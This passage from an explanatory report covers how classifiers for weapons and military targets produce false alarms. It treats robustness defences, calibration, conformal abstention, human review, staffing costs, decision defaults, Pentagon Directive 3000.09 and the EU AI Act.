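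*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares two smoothing methods on 500 MSTAR images. The first uses ordinary noise, and the second uses an image generator to draw the vehicle from ten other angles and then takes a vote. The table shows accuracy for different sizes of attack per pixel.

| Defence | No attack | Attack of 0.001 | Attack of 0.005 |
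|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Noise, σ = 0.002 | 99.5% | 59.6% | 0% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 28.9% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Ten synthetic views | 94.7% | 95.5% | 94.2% |

The radius formula helps explain why weak noise did so little. Even if 99% of the copies agreed, σ = 0.002 would give a radius of only 0.005. Changing all 16,384 pixels of a radar image by 0.001 moves it a distance of 0.128, about 27 times as far. Stronger noise hid the vehicles from the classifier, probably because it hadn't trained on noisy images.

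The synthetic views did far better, but they have no guarantee, and Brignac and colleagues leave attacks designed to defeat the image generator for future work. Every test image contained a vehicle, so the results, like those in *ARMOR*, concern misidentification and don't show how often the classifier would report a vehicle in an empty field.

### Can a stable classifier overlook real danger?

A model that ignores small changes may also ignore small signs of danger, an objection Jacobsen (2019) raised in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose a distant drone covers 3 by 3 pixels of an infrared image and is brighter than the sky by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the drone to a picture of empty sky changes the picture by 0.2 × √9 = 0.6. If a smoothed classifier labels the empty sky "no target" with a certified radius of 0.64, it is guaranteed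 to give the same label when the drone is there.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered a few pixels in images of handwritten digits so that people saw a different digit, for example a 5 instead of a 3. An ordinary model gave the same answer as people for about 80% of the successfully altered digits, while five models built to resist small changes did so for about 27% to 58%. Some of those models were meant to resist a different kind of change, but the pattern also held when the researchers varied only the strength of adversarial training.

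Another model came with a proof that it would keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the model's labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that changes of this size never alter the right answer.

A change of 0.4 is enough to redraw a digit. Robust photo classifiers usually train against changes of about 0.03, which would rarely hide a large object. The main concern is small or faint objects, and guns in security video and missiles on infrared sensors are often both small and faint. Muthukumar and colleagues argue that two changes of equal size can differ completely in meaning, so a single size limit will either leave out harmless changes or include dangerous ones.

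Two changes to training partly remedy this. Tramèr and colleagues found that also training robust models on rotated and shifted digits brought them closer to human judgment, though still not as close as the ordinary model. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) altered training images only outside the regions that people had marked as important. This raised accuracy on ordinary images while keeping much of the robustness. For a gun detector, annotators could mark the gun, so that the model learned to ignore small changes to the corridor but not to the gun. Developers should still measure the detection rate on the smallest and faintest real dangers before and after making a model more robust.

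### Correcting the stated confidence

Temperature scaling leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the last step, which turns scores into confidence. Normally, that step raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T, which the developer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled images kept out of training. An overconfident model needs a T above 1. Here is an example with invented scores:

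| | Score | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 4 | 87% | 67% |
| Truck | 2 | 12% | 24% |
| Other | 0 | 2% | 9% |

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the categories, so a truck that the model labels a launcher is still labeled a launcher. If the system declares a target only above 80% confidence, scaling would prevent this false alarm, but with two categories the developer could get the same result by raising the threshold. A threshold of 80% with T = 2 flags the same inputs as a threshold of 94% with T = 1, which is no scaling.

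Temperature scaling is still worth doing because it takes little compute and an operator who weighs the harm of a false alarm against that of a miss needs realistic probabilities. It can't correct for conditions missing from the labelled images, so choosing a temperature on the Air Force missile program's old data would not have revealed the program's overconfidence on the new data.

### Letting the classifier decline

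A classifier that gives a vehicle 0.46 for "truck" and 0.48 for "launcher" can abstain and pass the case to another check. The simplest rule requires the top category to have a minimum confidence and a minimum lead over the second. *INSPECT* (2026), a system that checks claims about assembly work in video, uses a rule like this.

Conformal prediction sets the rule from data. The classifier gives a set of possible categories instead of one, and the developer chooses how often the set must contain the right category. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Suppose the developer wants 90% coverage and has 99 labelled images that the classifier hasn't trained on:

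1. For each image, subtract the classifier's confidence in the correct category from 1. A high result means that the correct category looked unlikely.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Say it is 0.62.
3. For each new image, include every category with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

The doubtful vehicle gets the set {truck, launcher}, so the system abstains. A vehicle that scores 0.95 for "launcher" gets {launcher}. If no category reaches 0.38, the set is empty. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a set with several labels as a sign of uncertainty and an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify.

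The guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one will produce large sets. It requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, as *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. Roughly, this means the new image could just as well have been one of the 99 calibration images. A calibration set from summer therefore provides no guarantee for images taken in winter fog.

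Coverage is also an average over all inputs, which is a serious weakness when the danger is rare. Like overall accuracy, it can be almost perfect for a scanner that never reports a weapon. Developers can avoid this by calibrating each category separately, but a useful guarantee of 95% then requires at least 19 examples of the danger, and one of 99.9% requires at least 999.

Combining sets over time weakens the guarantee too. *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (2026) studies a vehicle that delays its choice of target while it gathers more observations. Keeping only the candidates that appear in every set narrows the list quickly, but if one set omits the true target, that target is lost for good. With ten independent observations at 95% coverage, the chance of losing the true target would be 40%.

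Systems can also test directly whether an input is unfamiliar. The surveillance study's face recogniser accepts a match only if the face is close enough to one it has stored, and otherwise labels it "unknown". In a test, it rejected all 4,069 strangers and still identified 97% of the pictures of known people. By the rule of three, it probably accepts fewer than 0.1% of strangers in similar photographs. A stricter limit reduced the share of known pictures it identified to 83% and could not reduce false matches, because there were already none.

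*Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025) describes a detector for infrared images that learns what ordinary background looks like and reports whatever doesn't fit. It gave few false alarms even at low thresholds. An unusual but harmless object, such as a bird or a hot chimney, could still cause a false alarm because it can stand out from the background just as a target does.

Deliberately altered images need a different test. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. An adversarially trained classifier was right on 55.9% of attacked images. With the detector added, 83.1% were either classified correctly or flagged, so the detector caught about three-fifths of the attacks that fooled the classifier. Flagged attacks can still do harm, because someone could overload a control room by sending it thousands of suspicious images.

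### A vision-language model as a second check

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. They can recognise many more kinds of object than a gun detector can, so one might identify a clarinet that the detector misclassifies as a rifle. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a check of this kind. A detector first proposes a region where an object might be, but its confidence depends on the object's size and visibility, so no single threshold works for every picture. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B then uses the cropped region and its own description of the whole picture to answer whether the object is there.

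Suppose a weapon detector raises 100 false alarms a day, and a second model checks every alarm, rejecting 90% of the false ones and accepting 95% of the real ones. False alarms fall to ten a day. But if the detector alone catches 95% of weapons, the two together catch about 90%, so misses nearly double. These figures are invented, and the benefit would be smaller if both models made mistakes on the same pictures.

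Limited evidence suggests caution about using a general model to check alarms. In *INSPECT*, a small verifier trained for the task recognised 11 of 20 false claims about the assembly work, while Qwen3-VL, a general model, recognised none. With only 20 claims, the general model's true recognition rate could be as high as 14%. It may also have answered that some pictures didn't show enough to decide, which would still have stopped an alarm. But a checker that accepts most claims would remove few false alarms.

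The wording of the question also matters. *When Prompts Override Vision* studies cases in which a prompt leads vision-language models to report things that aren't in the picture, so "What is this person holding?" is probably safer than "Is this the gun that the detector found?" Shifting the picture can also change the answer, as researchers found with a small Qwen3-VL model.

Adding a small specialised model may be enough to reduce false alarms. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) added one, a verifier, to software that looks for people from the air, and tested it on 4,200 frames with nobody in them. At a threshold of 0.3, the verifier reduced false detections from 0.338 to 0.165 per frame and took less than 0.05 milliseconds. Raising the threshold to 0.5 without the verifier reduced them much more, to 0.012, and adding the verifier reduced them further, to 0.004. A higher threshold can also cause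 the software to miss more people, so a fair comparison would hold the detection rate constant.

Larger and newer general models may be much better checkers than the ones in these tests. A school could test this by giving a model the school's log of past alarms, mixed with pictures of staff carrying replica guns, and counting how many false alarms and how many replicas the model rejects.

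## Which changes to the surrounding system reduce the harm?

A school or hospital usually buys its classifier and can't retrain it, but it can decide what must happen between a high score and a response. For example, it can set how many frames must score high, who looks at the picture and what that person may do next. Each extra check removes some false alarms but takes time and may reject some real alarms.

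### Agreement over several frames

Suppose a camera's classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames, and the system raises an alarm only if the classifier flags at least three of five successive frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in any given five frames is:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

Raising an alarm only when the classifier flags at least three of five frames can reduce false alarms and improve detection. Suppose errors in different frames are independent. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of frames that show no gun, the chance of a false alarm in five such frames is about one in 100,000. If it flags 90% of the frames that show a gun, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least three of the five.

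Both gains depend on errors being independent from frame to frame. If every error lasts for all five frames, as when a coat on a hook looks like a rifle, the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Most cameras probably have a mixture. Suppose lasting errors affect 0.1% of scenes and brief ones affect another 0.9%. The rule then reduces the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%, and requiring four or five frames would hardly reduce it further.

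If an alarm requires three flagged frames and the camera analyses one frame a second, the alarm comes two to four seconds after the first flagged frame. For a gun camera, that delay is short compared with the minutes police need to arrive. But a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in two seconds, which is more than its 48-metre stopping distance. Analysing ten frames a second would cut the shortest delay to 0.2 seconds, but neighbouring frames would be more alike and share more errors. The three-frame rule also misses any gun that is visible in only two frames.

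### A sensor that fails differently

A second sensor can catch errors that last for many frames, provided it responds to something else. This table assumes that each sensor wrongly flags 1% of harmless people and detects 90% of guns, with independent errors:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 90% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 81% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 2% | 99% |
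| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 97% |

Requiring two sensors to agree nearly doubles the number of missed targets, but adding a third sensor more than offsets the increase. Waiting for the slower sensor also adds delay.

A second sensor helps much less if it responds to the same thing as the first. Schools often run a handheld metal detector over a student who has set off a walk-through scanner. A laptop can set off both, because both respond to metal. The handheld detector helps staff find the object, but they still have to look in the bag to identify it.

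Some schools have gunshot detectors, which pick up the sound of gunfire and the muzzle flash. These provide good independent evidence, but only after someone has fired. If a camera's alarm required that evidence, the camera would no longer give early warning.

### What a reviewer can and can't do

Suppose a human reviewer checks each alarm, rejecting 99% of false alarms and accepting 98% of real alarms. If the classifier detects 95% of guns, the classifier and reviewer together detect 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. The reviewer therefore cuts false alarms by 99% but raises the share of guns missed from 5% to about 7%.

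Even this review may not be enough if the danger is very rare. At the imaginary building where one visitor in 100,000 is armed, the scanner raised 99,999 false alarms and 95 real ones in 1,000 days. The reviewer would reduce these to about 1,000 and 93, so 8.5% of the remaining alarms would be real. With the invented costs used earlier, sending armed police is worthwhile only if more than about 9% of alarms are real, so sending them to every alarm that passed review would still do slightly more harm than good.

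A second reviewer with the same error rates would leave about ten false alarms and 91 real ones if the two reviewers made independent errors. They probably wouldn't if both looked at the same picture, so the second reviewer would add more by checking another camera or calling someone at the scene.

The founder of VOLT AI, a Maryland company, says in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that a person investigates each flagged event "from different perspectives", and that he doesn't believe the Kenwood incident would happen with his system. But Omnilert's staff also checked the Kenwood image, and they forwarded it.

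It is unclear who would decide whether to respond to an alert from VOLT AI. Montgomery County, which planned to try the system in its schools in March 2026, told families that trained school staff would decide. VOLT AI's founder, however, said that confirmed alerts go directly to the school or a 911 dispatch centre. If an alert went straight to 911, police could be on their way before school staff had looked at it.

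### The staff that checking requires

The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) shows how much work verification takes. The state agency surveyed all 24 of Maryland's school systems and concluded that none of the detectors they were using or considering was completely accurate, so a person has to verify every alert. Fifteen of the school systems used nothing beyond handheld metal detectors, most often because of the cost and staff required.

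A walk-through scanner needs at least two people per lane, and school systems considered three or four per entrance ideal. One system estimated that a full-time employee costs $82,000 a year, so four would cost $328,000. An AI scanner costs about $100,000 to buy and set up. Instead of hiring, most schools use teachers, administrators and security staff who already have other work. The centre warns that these staff may be less vigilant and apply the rules inconsistently, so they may not match the imaginary reviewer's 99% and 98%.

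The number of alerts matters as much as the number of staff. If Baltimore City's scanners raise 4,200 alerts each morning across 27 schools, each school averages about 156. At 30 seconds a bag, two staff members would each spend 39 minutes searching before classes could start.

Cameras raise far fewer alerts, so a district's central safety office can usually check them for every school, but someone has to be available whenever the cameras are running. The Kenwood alert, for example, arrived just after seven in the evening. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week), which would cost around $344,000 a year at the Maryland salary. One school system reported paying $2,000 to $5,000 a year for camera licences and monitoring services. At that price, a vendor's reviewers presumably serve dozens of customers at once, so a buyer should ask how many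 alerts each reviewer handles.

Training for detector operators lasted between an hour and a day. The centre recommends that training cover everything from the first alarm to the end of the search. Some school systems weren't sure whether school staff or police should conduct searches.

Seven school systems said the detectors had made their schools safer, but the centre found no definitive research showing that the detectors reduce incidents. The law behind the study, the Maryland General Assembly's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools*, set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for the final report, which the centre planned to have include formal evaluations of the technology's effectiveness and bias. The centre can't publish information about individual schools or school systems, so parents won't be able to use the report to compare false alarms between districts.

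### Matching the response to the evidence

A school can reserve the most harmful responses, such as sending armed officers, for the strongest evidence, and respond to weaker evidence in less harmful ways. The table uses the earlier formula and assumes that a missed gun does 10,000 units of harm and that any of the responses would prevent it. The harm figures are invented.

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Worthwhile if the chance of a gun exceeds |
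|---|---|---|
| A guard looks at other cameras | 1 | 0.01% |
| A member of staff approaches the person | 20 | 0.2% |
| The school locks down | 200 | 2% |
| Armed officers confront the person | 1,000 | 9% |

Graded responses prevent a weak detection from causing an armed confrontation. But if staff finish each step before starting the next, a real attacker gains several minutes. Approaching someone who really has a gun is also dangerous, so approaching a person makes sense only when the evidence is weak.

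Staff can avoid much of the delay by starting each step before the previous one is finished. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived two minutes after police dispatched the call. If officers had set out while reviewers spent a minute checking the image, the review would not have delayed the response to a real gun, and a cancellation could have turned the officers back. The dispatcher would have to tell officers that nobody had confirmed the alert, or they might arrive expecting a gunman, as the first officer at Kenwood did.

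### One channel for alerts and cancellations

In their lawsuit, the Kenwood students accuse school officials of using the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district had a protocol, but no reliable way to ensure that everyone who saw an alert also saw its cancellation.

Sending alerts to fewer people would reduce the chance that someone acts on one that has been cancelled. If each of the Kenwood alert's 15 recipients had a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and acting on the alert, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98^15, or 26%. With three recipients, it would be 6%. Maryland's school systems send camera alerts to several people so that someone will respond if others are unavailable. If each person has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that nobody responds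 is one in 1,000 with three recipients, so twelve more would add very little protection.

It is safer to keep each alert in one shared record, with its current status in large type above the picture. Reviewers cancel an alert by changing that record, and only the person on duty may pass an alert to the police. A worried principal calls that person, which takes perhaps a minute. The police also check the record before sending officers.

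A single channel can also fail, for instance if the person on duty doesn't answer, so it needs a backup. Anyone who sees a gun in person should call the police directly.

### If nobody decides in time

Every system needs a default for cases in which the evidence conflicts or no reviewer has responded. Suppose a military reviewer rejects 99% of false targets and accepts 98% of real ones, but has time to examine only 80% of them. The result depends on what happens to the other 20%:

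| Default for unreviewed targets | Attacks per 100 false targets | Attacks per 100 real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Don't attack without approval | 0.8 | 78.4 |
| Attack unless the reviewer objects | 20.8 | 98.4 |

The classifier and the reviewer are equally good in both rows, but the second default produces 26 times as many attacks on false targets.

American doctrine may be moving towards the second default. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The guidance describes humans initiating actions in current practice, and future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The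 official was describing present systems, so the statement could be consistent with the guidance.

The best default depends on how much harm waiting would do. A drone that can't tell a truck from a launcher can usually keep watching. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and they could die if they hold fire. A car whose camera and radar disagree can warn the driver and brake gently. For a warning of nuclear attack, the safer default is to wait for radar confirmation.

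### Limits on alarms and conditions for switching off

An operator can also limit how many alarms each reviewer receives per hour. If alarms arrive at random and each takes one minute to check, a new alarm waits an average of r/(2(1 − r)) minutes before review starts, where r is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is 30 seconds at 30 alarms an hour and four and a half minutes at 54. At 60, the queue grows without limit.

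Limiting each reviewer to 30 alarms an hour would prevent long queues and rushed decisions, but the operator still has to decide what happens to the extra alarms. Passing them to another reviewer costs money. Dropping the lowest-scoring ones avoids that expense, but it has the same effect as raising the threshold, so the system will miss more real targets.

Operators should decide before installation when they would switch the system off. Otherwise, they may tolerate a system that gradually gets worse. Suppose a building normally has ten false alarms a week and the operator agrees to suspend the system after any week with 25 or more. Random variation alone would trigger a suspension only about once in 400 years. If a software update tripled the rate to 30 a week, the chance of suspension after the first week would be 84%.

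A school could also turn the system off when a sensor breaks, no reviewer is available or a new version of the model hasn't been tested. Whenever the system is off, the school needs a fallback, such as the walk-through detector that Hempfield Area High School kept during its Wi-Fi trial.

These changes work only if someone counts the errors. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials for three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the Pentagon's guidelines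 recommend such monitoring, and the division that teaches staff about them had filled only three of its ten posts.

### What the Pentagon's weapons policy requires

The main American policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a weapon to stop or get more input from the operator if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended. This rule wouldn't prevent a confident misidentification, because a truck that the weapon mistakes for a launcher may well be inside those limits.

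Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces start using it. They must confirm that operators can switch off its functions and that someone will monitor its surroundings and data for changes. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially, so moving a recognition model from desert to snow might require one.

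The directive leaves large gaps:

- Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need the senior review.
- Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment don't need it either. A modern version of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003 would probably qualify for this exemption.
- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.
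- The policy excludes systems that aren't weapons, which may leave out software that only recommends targets, such as the platform involved in the Minab strike.

The directive sets no maximum rate of misidentification. Officials must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but the directive doesn't define "acceptable".

This policy is likely to change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The new version was still not public in late September, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

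Some senators want to put similar requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require weapons to let people intervene and to record how they selected targets, and it would create a database of failures and near misses. With a targeting record for Barisha, investigators could have checked how Maven labelled the vehicle. This was only a committee draft, and the Pentagon office that would check the weapons' reliability faced a proposed two-thirds cut to its budget.

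International rules are weaker. A nonbinding draft UN text on autonomous weapons required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before an attack until September 2026, when American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which cites the Washington Post.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires civilian systems that it classes as high-risk to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. Suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the law sets no minimum, so a supplier could state an overall accuracy of 99% for a detector whose alarms are nearly all false. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

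The Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

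These duties may not cover every alarm described so far. Software that looks only for guns isn't clearly on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although software used to dispatch emergency services is. Medical software can count as high-risk under the EU's rules for medical devices, and automatic braking falls mainly under separate vehicle rules.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

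Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the AI Act sets a limit on false alarms, the number of reviewers an operator must employ or rules for who may send armed officers. The American braking standard and the FTC's settlement with Evolv don't set these rules for schools either. A school district that wants a maximum false-alarm rate, access to the alarm log and the right to cancel therefore has to negotiate these terms before it signs the contract.
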